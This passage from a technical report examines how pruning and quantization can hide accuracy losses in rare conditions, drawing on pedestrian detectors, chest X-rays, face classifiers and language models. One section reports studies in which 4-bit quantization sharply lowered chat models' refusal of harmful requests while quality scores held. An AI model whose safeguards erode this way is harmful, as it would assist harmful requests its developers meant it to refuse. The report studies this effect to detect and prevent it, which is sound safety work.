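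Next, engineers set a limit Bₖ for each condition, which can be stricter where a mistake would do more harm. The compressed model passes only if

Lₖ ≤ Bₖ for every condition k.

The model must pass every condition, so a gain in one cannot offset a loss in another. With a one-point loss limit for each condition, the model in the table above passes three conditions and fails the fourth by 39 points, so the engineers reject it.

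### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports a pedestrian detector's results separately for each condition, as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses a camera image to classify the object as a person or not.

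At a workshop, the team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe. Needless braking is harder to control, because a driver can brake for a person the system has missed but cannot counteract a sudden stop. Based on these hazards, they required the detector to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The operating domain covers only country roads in clear daytime weather, with at most one pedestrian, so the results do not support claims about pedestrians at night.

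Borg and colleagues chose eight conditions, some for technical reasons and some to check for unfair differences between groups. They also kept a set of verification images that the developers had not used. The table gives some results for the detector alone.

| Condition | Images | Pedestrians missed | Pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 4,255 | 97.9% |
| Within 50 metres | 92,028 | 165 | 99.8% |
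| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 98.7% |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 93.9% |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 165 | 84.0% |

"Occluded" here means the pedestrian touches the edge of the image while entering or leaving the camera's view. Such images make up 0.5% of the set, the same share as pedestrians at night in the worked example. The detector missed 16% of them, more than twice the 7% the team allowed within 50 metres. There were also 165 misses among all pedestrians within 50 metres, so nearly every miss at close range was probably at the edge of the image.

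SMIRK also has a filter that rejects images unlike its training data, to prevent needless braking. With the filter on, the system missed 22% of occluded pedestrians, but it still met the limit because it missed only 3.2% of all pedestrians within 50 metres.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. They logged its weakness on occluded pedestrians as a known error and called it expected, since occlusion is a familiar difficulty. They applied the limits separately to children, and the detector passed because most of the children it missed were more than 80 metres away. They did not apply the limits separately to occluded pedestrians. If the 7% limit had applied to every condition, the detector would have failed.

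SMIRK may still detect a person in time after missing them at the edge of one frame, because they may be in full view in the next. The complete system braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. It hit the pedestrian in two of them, which began with the person only 15 or 20 metres ahead. But 25 scenarios is a small sample, and a system that misses people as they step into view loses braking time in the situations where it has the least.

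If a compressed version of this detector had to keep 99.9% of the original's total detections, it could still lose 198 of them. If all 198 were occluded pedestrians, the detection rate in that condition would fall from 84% to 65%. Limiting the loss in each condition would prevent this, but even a compressed model that lost nothing would still miss 16% of occluded pedestrians. Each condition therefore needs a minimum detection rate as well as a maximum loss.

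### Searching for weak subsets

People can list only the conditions they think of, so researchers have developed software that automatically searches for subsets of the data where a model performs poorly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that a subset's expected error exceed the overall average by more than a set threshold, and that its members have enough in common for a person to interpret it. Without the second requirement, the software could return all the model's mistakes as one subset. To look for damage from compression, engineers can instead search for subsets where the compressed model's error is much higher than the original model's.

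Some methods search for weaknesses across combinations of named attributes. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to tag pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing colour. They looked for single attributes and pairs with high error rates. For a detector trained on the BDD100k driving data, one of the weakest subsets contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, about 16 points above the average. Because CLIP assigns some tags wrongly, the team checked 60 images per attribute by hand and used the results to correct the error rates. Engineers can easily act on the findings by collecting more images with the same attributes, but the method cannot find a weakness that none of the attributes describes.

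Other methods need no recorded attributes and group images that a neural network represents similarly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied one to chest X-rays in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* and found groups on which accuracy was below 60%, although it was near 90% on most groups. Sorting the images by recorded attributes such as age and sex had not revealed any group that weak.

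Researchers found a group of 738 skin-lesion images on which the model was only 5% accurate. The group made up about 1% of the test images, so these errors lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. However, only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers. The researchers also grouped images partly by the model's own predictions, which may have concentrated many false alarms in this group.

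Another approach is to look for unusual inputs directly. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) scored handwritten digits by how closely the activity they caused in a network resembled that caused by its training data. The network misclassified 0.87% of all test digits but 11% of the 356 most unusual ones, nearly 13 times the average rate. Volunteers who compared unusual and common digits noticed that the unusual fours often had a closed, triangular top, a shape found in only 6% of the fours in the training data.

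Searches for hidden failures can miss them, so finding none is only weak evidence that a model has none. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how an image was taken. Grouping images by a network's internal representation may therefore fail to separate the differences that cause errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a further problem for object detectors. Many methods calculate errors for whole images, so they can overlook a single missed object in a scene that the detector otherwise handles well. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues trained models with known weaknesses to see which ones the searches would find. Success depended on how many weaknesses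 a model had and what features defined them, neither of which engineers know in advance for a real model.

Finding a weak subset is not conclusive either. In experiments for *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people who saw the same group of images formed different ideas about what was wrong, and a description that fitted most of the group did not always predict where else the model would fail. Software that examines thousands of subsets will also find some that look weak by chance, so *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats the results of such a search as candidates, not confirmed findings. Engineers can test a candidate by writing down a definition of the subset, collecting new images that fit it and measuring the loss again. If the loss is real, they add the subset to the check as another condition.

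### Objections to per-condition checks

The number of conditions to test grows quickly when attributes are combined. Gannamaneni and colleagues calculated that nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single conditions and 144 pairs, or 162 in total. Combinations of three add another 672. Each condition needs enough test cases to measure a loss, and the more conditions there are, the more likely a good model is to fail one by chance.

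Borg and colleagues tested the whole SMIRK system in 25 scenarios, reduced from 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle. Together, the 25 scenarios include every possible pair of values. This reduction is sensible, but the tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

Hüger instead directs limited testing effort to the highest-priority frames. In a trial with 200 frames, 98.5% of the chosen frames contained a missed pedestrian in one of the listed conditions, against 34% of a random sample. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because only 366 of the 1,000 available frames belonged to any listed condition, so a random sample was unlikely to score much above 37%. The method also could not supply missing data. A random sample contained no night frames, and the prioritised sample contained the only two available.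 Hüger's answer is to publish the results with a statement of which conditions have too little evidence. For a safety claim, a condition with only two frames should count as untested.

Conditions can also overlap. For example, a pedestrian at night may be half hidden by a parked car. The weighted-loss identity requires conditions that don't overlap, because otherwise it counts some cases twice. A per-condition check can use overlapping conditions, but it can miss a failure in their combination. Suppose 25 of the 500 pedestrians at night are half hidden. A limit of two percentage points for night allows 10 lost detections, and if all 10 are among those 25 pedestrians, the loss for that group is 40 points. The loss for any condition is an average, so it can hide a larger loss in a smaller group. Engineers can't keep subdividing conditions indefinitely, so they should use the hazard analysis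 to identify which combinations are both plausible and dangerous, and check those separately.

The most fundamental objection is that nobody can list a hazard they have not thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that a list is limited by its author's understanding and can become obsolete as new treatments or diseases appear. Reviewing a model's mistakes, as their radiologist did, depends less on prior expectations, but a person may not notice a pattern in a handful of rare cases. Their automatic grouping separated patients with and without chest drains quite well, but it found no useful division in X-rays of arms and legs. None of these methods can measure the accuracy loss on a case that is missing from the test images, such as a person in a wheelchair at night.

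To look for these failures, engineers can run the compressed model and the reference model on large amounts of unlabelled driving footage and inspect the frames where the outputs differ. Those frames will include any detection in that footage that compression has lost, even if nobody had thought of the condition that caused the loss. The comparison misses situations that the cameras never recorded, but unlabelled footage is far cheaper to collect than labelled test images, so it can cover many more rare events.

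## Which cases do compressed models get wrong?

Researchers have compared the answers of compressed and uncompressed networks case by case since 2019. The experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because they used image classifiers that are small by today's standards and mostly compressed them by pruning. But later work still relies on their methods and explanations, and some disagreements from that period remain unresolved.

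### Images whose answer changes

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether compression harms all image classes equally. They trained 30 networks for each setting because two networks with different random starting weights disagree on some images even without compression, so a single pair could not have shown which differences compression caused. Their largest experiment used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

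For each class, they calculated how far its accuracy lay above or below the network's overall accuracy, and tested whether compression had changed this difference. For example, if pruning lowers overall accuracy by 4 points and accuracy on crabs by 10, the drop for crabs is 6 points larger than the overall drop. For each image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 reference networks with the most common answer among the 30 compressed ones. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. This comparison also works on unlabelled images.

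| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images whose usual answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
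| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The version with half its weights removed lost 0.8 points of accuracy, which would meet an absolute budget of one point, yet accuracy on 170 classes moved significantly away from the average. Some of these classes improved, but the average drop was much larger than the average gain, so a few classes accounted for most of the loss.

The smallest counts in the table mean little. At the team's 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem to change by chance, and 58 did with 16-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers also lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet the usual answer changed on 2,019 images. Roughly 2,000 of the image changes in each row are therefore probably random differences between separately trained groups of networks. Allowing for chance, 8-bit quantization had a real but modest effect on classes and hardly any on individual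 images, while 90% pruning had a large effect on both.

The images whose classification changed after pruning were already difficult. The reference networks were right on only 40% of them, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 volunteers examined 1,230 images, they judged that 44% of the changed ones required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. Some of the changes are therefore on images with no clear correct answer, and these matter less for safety than a missed pedestrian.

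### Errors on different groups of people

A year later, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) applied the same approach to a ResNet-18 that classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Removing 95% of the network's weights lowered its accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows the effect on two kinds of error, calculated from the paper's baseline rates and relative increases. A false positive is a person the network wrongly calls blond, and a miss is a blond person it fails to identify.

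| Group | False positives before | False positives after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 3.1% | 22.0% | 29.6% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Younger men | 0.8% | 0.9% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Older men | 1.1% | 2.3% | 66.9% | 71.5% |

False positives doubled among older men but rose by only 13% overall. The doubling amounts to about one extra error per hundred older men who are not blond. Misses, where the model fails to identify a blond person as blond, rose more in absolute terms, by 7.5 points overall. Accuracy still fell by only 1.3 points, because most people in the photographs are not blond and misses therefore have little effect on it.

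Hooker and colleagues linked the uneven damage to rarity. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. The increase in misses supports this explanation in relative terms but contradicts it in absolute terms. The miss rate rose by 7.7 percentage points for blond women and 5.3 for blond men. But before compression, the network correctly identified 81% of blond women and only 37% of blond men, so compression eliminated about 10% of the correct identifications for women and about 14% for men.

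Quantization again did less damage than heavy pruning. Both 8-bit versions had an accuracy of 94.65%, and the usual answer changed on just over 400 images, compared with 5,057 after 95% pruning.

### Gradients and curvature

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, proposed a mathematical explanation. It concerns the training loss, a penalty that grows when a network gives wrong or hesitant answers. Let R be the increase in the average penalty for one group after pruning, and d the distance between the original and pruned weights, treated as two points in space. Then

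R ≤ ‖g‖d + ½λd² + terms of order d³.

The gradient g gives the direction in which the group's penalty rises fastest as the weights change, and its length ‖g‖ is how steep that rise is. The curvature λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), measures how quickly the slope can increase. The same pruning can raise the penalty more for a group with a steep gradient or high curvature.

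Small groups tend to have steep gradients because of where training stops. Training ends near a point where the gradient for the whole data set is zero, but the gradients of the separate groups need not be. With 900 images in group A and 100 in group B, the balance is

900g_A + 100g_B = 0,

so B's gradient is nine times as long as A's and points the opposite way. Suppose that the two lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, the curvatures are 2 and 6, and pruning moves the weights by a distance of 0.5. Without the smaller terms, the bound is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 for A and 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 for B.

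Curvature depends partly on how close a group's cases are to the decision boundary. For a two-class network, Tran and colleagues showed that the bound on λ contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the network's output for a case. This factor is 0.25 for an undecided output of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a confident output of 0.99, which fits the observation that rounding mostly changes borderline answers.

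The team tested the explanation on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with a network that classified ethnicity. As they pruned more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, which made up 42% of the images. Accuracy for the smallest group, with 7% of the images, started much lower and dropped sharply.

However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage. The actual first-order change is ‖g‖d cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the movement of the weights. If pruning moves the weights downhill for a group, that group's penalty falls, however steep the gradient. The approximation is also less accurate for large changes, such as removing 90% of the weights.

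Rare groups do not always fall further behind as pruning increases. When Tran and colleagues pruned a smaller network, the gap between the most and least accurate age groups was 17.9 points at 30% pruning and 13.4 points at 90%, without any attempt to reduce it. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 54.6% to 55.9%. When they retrained the heavily pruned network to equalise the groups' penalties, the gap shrank to 5 points, but overall accuracy was only 47.2%. A small gap is a poor safety target on its own, because a network can achieve it by doing worse on the groups it used to handle well.

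### Rare diseases in chest X-rays

The strongest evidence that pruning harms rare classes comes from medicine. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two collections of chest X-rays, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. The data were long-tailed, meaning a few findings were common and most were rare. The rarest had fewer than 100 training images and the most common had over 70,000. For each collection, the team trained 30 networks and set growing shares of their weights to zero, starting with the smallest.

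Average precision across all findings did not drop significantly until 65% of the weights had been removed in one collection and 60% in the other. Rarer findings tended to tolerate less pruning before their own average precision fell by a fifth. The rank correlations between a finding's frequency and the amount of pruning it tolerated were 0.61 and 0.93, where 1 would mean that frequency predicted the order perfectly. At 95% pruning, rarer findings had also tended to lose a larger share of their average precision, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

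Part of this last correlation comes from how average precision is calculated. A network that ranks X-rays at random has an average precision about equal to the share of images with the disease. If a common finding appears in 40% of images and starts with an average precision of 0.60, random ranking would reduce its score to about 0.40, a loss of a third. If a rare finding appears in 0.1% of images and starts at 0.10, random ranking would reduce its score to about 0.001, a loss of 99%. Relative losses under heavy pruning therefore exaggerate the difference between rare and common diseases, but this effect does not explain why rare ones begin to decline earlier.

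Besides frequency, co-occurrence also had an influence, as diseases that often occur in the same patients lost accuracy in similar ways. For example, emphysema is much more common than pneumomediastinum, which is air in the space between the lungs. From this difference alone, Holste and colleagues would have expected a dissimilarity score of about 0.58 between the two diseases' curves, but the actual score was 0.18. One possible reason is that the network recognises both diseases partly through the same features, so the features preserved for the common disease also help it recognise the rare one.

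The team also looked for X-rays on which the unpruned and the 90% pruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest findings appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these images as in the rest, and four or more diseases appeared together 3.2 times as often. Six radiologists rated such images as slightly lower in quality and slightly harder to diagnose, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant with 240 images.

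### Noise, blur and bad weather

Testing on corrupted images is another way to look for hidden damage. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 with their ImageNet networks. On images with shot noise (random specks, as in a photograph taken in poor light), networks pruned by 90% were 40% less accurate than the reference networks. On images with altered brightness, they were only 8% less accurate.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) set an accuracy-loss budget of 0.5 points and measured how much of a network they could prune before exceeding it. They tested clean images and, separately, images with each of several kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the kinds of corruption. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, and the last classifies ImageNet.

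| Network | What they removed | Possible pruning, clean images | Possible pruning, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | Single weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | Single weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | Single weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | Single weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 appear equally compressible on clean images, but only WRN16-8 tolerates almost as much pruning, on average, on corrupted ones. Testing only on clean images would not have revealed this difference. Tolerance also varies widely between kinds of corruption. The small ResNet20 behaved much the same on JPEG-compressed images as on clean ones, but under several kinds of noise, almost any pruning exceeded the accuracy-loss budget.

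Retraining could repair much of the damage. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine kinds of corruption to the training images, accuracy on other kinds became more stable as they pruned. But for some of those other kinds, the amount they could prune was still much lower than on clean images or varied widely between runs. The training and test corruptions also came from the same four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). The researchers expected less benefit against anything very different, and advised against pruning at all if unexpected conditions might occur in use.

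Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) reported more encouraging results in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They pruned up to 70% of several CIFAR-10 networks and trained them further. Average accuracy on corrupted images stayed the same or improved, except in one network that lost accuracy after they had removed about 60% of its channels. This result does not necessarily conflict with the table. VGG16 could lose about 81% of its weights before exceeding the 0.5-point budget on corrupted images, so a test that stops at 70% may not reach the point where accuracy starts to fall. Mitra and colleagues also averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, which could hide a loss of accuracy on noisy images.

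*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence in favour of pruning. It compared six pruning methods on five CIFAR-10 networks, with five training runs for each combination. The two traditional methods, which remove weights during or after ordinary training, made networks less robust to image corruption, especially at high levels of pruning. Hooker and colleagues had used one of these two methods. Two "rewinding" methods prune a trained network, return to an early point in training and train the remaining weights again. They made networks somewhat more robust than the unpruned ones without reducing accuracy on clean images. The last two methods, which search for a good subset of random weights instead of training them, improved robustness even more.

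The choice of method therefore explains only some of the disagreement. Liebenwein and colleagues retrained their networks with the original learning-rate schedule, which is very similar to one of the rewinding methods, and still found damage. Network size may also matter, since Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some of their methods worked better on larger networks. The most successful methods also have a drawback for a safety case, because they build a substantially different network instead of a close copy of the reference model, so engineers have to repeat more of the original safety tests.

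### Confidence in wrong answers

A car can rely on another sensor or slow down when its model is unsure, but this works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Engineers call such a model well calibrated. (This is unrelated to the calibration data used in quantization.) If a well-calibrated model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 objects, about 90 of its answers should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of cases. If the model is right on only 80 of those 100 objects, that bin has a gap of 10 points.

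Mitra and colleagues found that pruning single weights reduced calibration error at every pruning level they tested, up to 70%. Removing whole channels reduced the error or left it unchanged at levels up to about 40% or 50%, depending on the network, and the error rose only slightly at higher levels. Corrupted images worsened calibration, but pruning did not worsen it further. At the highest severity of corruption, the error was several times larger than on clean images in both pruned and unpruned networks.

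But calibration error can also fall because a model has stopped working. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights and tested their factual knowledge. Some of the largest improvements in calibration came from versions that got almost every answer wrong and had almost no confidence in their answers. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is zero for a model that is right 1% of the time and 1% confident, even though that model is useless.

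Wu and colleagues also found that, under mild to moderate compression, median confidence was still about 0.4 to 0.6 on answers that compression had turned from right to wrong. The equivalent for a car would be a detector that misses a pedestrian without reporting low confidence, so that no fallback takes over. Calibration therefore needs its own check under each condition, especially for answers that compression has made wrong.

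### Detectors and driving models

Recent studies have tested compressed detectors in bad conditions, but they mostly report averages. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) covers YOLO-family detectors on images with noise, blur and compression artefacts. It reports that 8-bit versions with fixed scales ran 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast as the originals but lost about 3–7% of their mAP on clean images, several times the usual 1% limit. Calibrating with degraded images brought no consistent improvement, so adding foggy frames to the calibration set is not a dependable way to protect performance in fog.

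*CrowdCC* (2026) describes a larger test with 26 models that count people in crowds. On one of its four data sets, haze increased the counting error by an average of 39% at full precision and 37% at 8 bits. The figures were 54% and 49% for snow, 17% and 15% for rain, and 49% and 51% for random noise. Quantization apparently did not make these models more sensitive to bad weather.

However, these percentages compare each version with its own error on clean images. If quantization raises the clean error from 10 people to 11, the error in haze rises from 13.9 to about 15.1. Quantization then adds about 1.2 people to the error in haze and 1 to the error on clean images, even though the model's relative sensitivity has fallen. An average over 26 models can also hide one that performs badly.

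Night may be a greater danger than fog for object detectors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that three uncompressed detectors trained on clear daytime scenes did worst at night and lost little in fog when tested in other conditions. If the explanation from gradients and curvature is right, compression should also do more damage at night, because more pedestrians will then have confidence values close to the threshold. Engineers would have to test this prediction by scoring a detector and its compressed version on the same night images.

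Pruning can remove most of a detector's parameters without lowering its average performance. In *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025), three detectors lost 65–70% of their parameters and gained between 0.5% and 0.7% in mean average precision (mAP) on KITTI, a set of driving images. They may still have become less accurate in some conditions.

Examples in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) show that compression can both introduce and correct dangerous mistakes in large driving models that also answer questions about a scene. The output of one pruned version of a model with 10 billion weights described following a car and mentioned a cyclist only as a secondary detail. In another scene, the unpruned model gave the wrong answer about a zebra crossing, although its explanation mentioned a pedestrian there. A version pruned by a different method answered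 correctly and named the pedestrian. These single examples cannot establish how often either outcome occurs.

Common objects can also be at risk. *Prune2Drive* (2025) speeds up driving models by discarding some of the image patches they process, rather than weights. Its method keeps patches that differ from one another, so it can discard too much of a large, uniformly coloured object. In the published failure cases, it kept few patches of an orange bus and three white vehicles. A method that compares patches by their features would be more likely to keep a small, oddly coloured object.

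### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Such requests are a small part of ordinary use, so compression can make a model much less likely to refuse them while hardly changing its average quality. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for this effect in 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a small Llama model in a 4-bit format called GPTQ, even though the model's quality score rose by 8.5 points.

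Seven of the nine cases used GPTQ or AWQ, both 4-bit methods. No 5- to 8-bit format changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points. Kadadekar used AI models to label the answers. Labels from a second, stronger model matched about 90% of the originals, and all nine cases remained.

The number of bits does not determine how quantization affects a model's safety behaviour. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights at 4 bits. A Llama model complied with 34.8% of 400 harmful requests, down from 45.0% before quantization, but it also refused more harmless requests with similar wording. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart. In a different test, a Qwen model's rate of producing harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change.

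Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors changed the models' results by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the estimated effect. Halving the real errors reduced the Llama model's change from 10.3 points to 5.8.

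This is roughly what the first-order term ‖g‖d cos φ would predict. Its sign depends on the direction rounding moves the weights, and its size is proportional to the distance they move. Tran and colleagues' upper bound contains only the distance, so it is the same for a harmful rounding and a harmless one of the same size. Two 4-bit versions of one model can therefore differ in safety, and testing one provides little information about the other. In Kaya's experiments, a second 4-bit format changed neither the Llama nor the Qwen model.

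Ordinary quantization methods also do nothing specific to preserve refusal. They choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original on calibration text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this objective contains no signal to prevent a change in behaviour. Similarly, quantizing a detector to minimise average error over ordinary driving frames gives no extra weight to pedestrians at night.

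If the objective causes these errors, changing it should help. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a quantization method that adjusts its settings to keep harmful and harmless requests distinct inside the model. The method restored refusals that a language model had lost during earlier fine-tuning, and took 40 minutes on one consumer graphics processor for a model with 7 billion weights. Engineers could try a similar objective for hazards they have already identified.

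### Common and rare knowledge

If compression always sacrificed rare cases first, language models would lose obscure facts before famous ones. Wu and colleagues tested this with 11 compression methods and about 14,000 questions from a benchmark called PopQA. They divided the questions into three equal groups according to how many people had viewed the Wikipedia page of the person or thing in question. For each group they calculated the retention rate,

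r = accuracy after compression ÷ accuracy before.

In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, the models retained a larger share of the rare facts they knew than of the common ones. With widely used 4-bit methods, retention for each group of facts stayed within about 5 percentage points of the overall rate. With pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small block, retention was 23 to 40 points above the overall rate for rare facts and 4 to 14 points below it for common facts.

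Common facts still had the highest accuracy. For example, a model might answer 50% of common and 15% of rare questions correctly before compression, and 35% and 12% afterwards. It then retains 70% of its common knowledge and 80% of its rare knowledge. Unlike the result for blond men and women, this one does not depend on the choice of measure, because if a model starts out more accurate on one group and retains a smaller share of its correct answers there, it also loses more percentage points on that group and its errors grow by a larger proportion.

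The pattern was weaker on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, where rare facts did better in 82 of 105 combinations. It also largely disappeared under the strongest compression, which destroyed most knowledge of every kind. Rare facts may do better because the few obscure questions a model answers correctly are unusually easy. For instance, the model may guess a person's nationality from their name, and still be able to after compression.

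Wu and colleagues found equally mixed effects on social bias. Earlier studies had too, and some reported that moderate quantization made models fairer. One 3-bit method raised a Llama model's preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and lowered it by about 4 in sentences with female ones, for an overall change close to zero.

### What would reconcile the results

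Rarity alone does not reliably predict which conditions will lose accuracy. It predicted the losses fairly well in chest X-rays, but the result for blond men and women reversed depending on the measure, and for facts in language models rarity predicted the opposite of what happened. Rare cases are often at risk for other reasons, such as having few training examples, low accuracy before compression, or confidence values close to the threshold. A rare case with none of these weaknesses, such as an ambulance with flashing lights that make it easy to see, may survive compression well. A distant pedestrian in dark clothes may be more at risk, despite being a common case, because it is hard to detect.

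A test could separate the effects of rarity and difficulty by sorting objects into four groups: common and easy, common and difficult, rare and easy, and rare and difficult. An object would count as difficult if the reference model's confidence is close to the threshold. If difficulty is what matters, compression should mainly harm the two difficult groups, however common their members are. If rarity has its own effect, compression should harm the rare and easy group more than the common and easy one.

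Such a test would need several compression methods, with and without retraining, because Diffenderfer and colleagues found that robustness can fall with one method and rise with another. It would also need random weight errors of the same size, as in Kaya's experiments, to separate the effect of a particular rounding from the effect of any disturbance. It should report the loss in percentage points, the growth in errors and the share of correct answers retained, because the choice of measure can change whether blond men or blond women appear worse affected.

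Engineers can use the reference model's confidence values to decide which conditions to check first. Those with many detections just above the threshold are the most likely to lose some. But the losses also depend on the direction of the rounding errors, which confidence values do not show. Engineers therefore still have to measure the loss on the exact compressed version they intend to install, and measure it again whenever they change the format or requantize with different settings.

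## How can a limit be derived from the harm a mistake would cause?

To derive a limit from harm, engineers start with the injuries they are willing to risk and work back to the accuracy the model needs. Drug developers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

### How medicine sets a margin

When an effective treatment for a deadly disease exists, giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Developers instead compare the new drug with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. They must set a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable loss of benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) divides this decision into two steps.

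M1 is the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. M2 is the largest part of that benefit that doctors would accept losing. M2 cannot exceed M1, because a new drug without any of that benefit is no better than a placebo.

One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points. The data were also compatible with a benefit as small as 2.1 points, and the FDA used this cautious figure as M1. Doctors judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

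M1 comes from data, but M2 is a judgement that feasibility influences. The FDA acknowledges that developers of heart drugs often set M2 at half of M1, partly because a stricter margin would require an impractically large trial. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does not accept a fraction of the benefit as a clinical justification by itself, because losing half of a large benefit may mean many more deaths. If no feasible trial could rule out a harmful loss, developers should admit this instead of choosing an arbitrary margin they can meet. By that standard, the MLPerf limits would not qualify as safety margins, because MLPerf's organisers based them mostly on what quantization could achieve.

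### What carries over to a compressed model

For a compressed model, M1 corresponds to the harm that the reference model prevents. Suppose drivers without automatic braking hit the pedestrian in 50 of every 10,000 dangerous encounters, and a braking system with the reference model reduces this to 20. M1 is then 30 collisions per 10,000 encounters, or 0.3 percentage points. If engineers want to keep at least half of the benefit, M2 is 0.15 points. A one-point limit on the same scale would let collisions rise from 20 to 120, so a compressed model could pass and still leave pedestrians worse off than with no braking system.

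This calculation needs a realistic alternative to the model. A driver-assistance system has one, since the person can drive without it. A driverless car cannot drive without its model, so engineers would have to compare the model with a human driver or set an absolute limit on harm.

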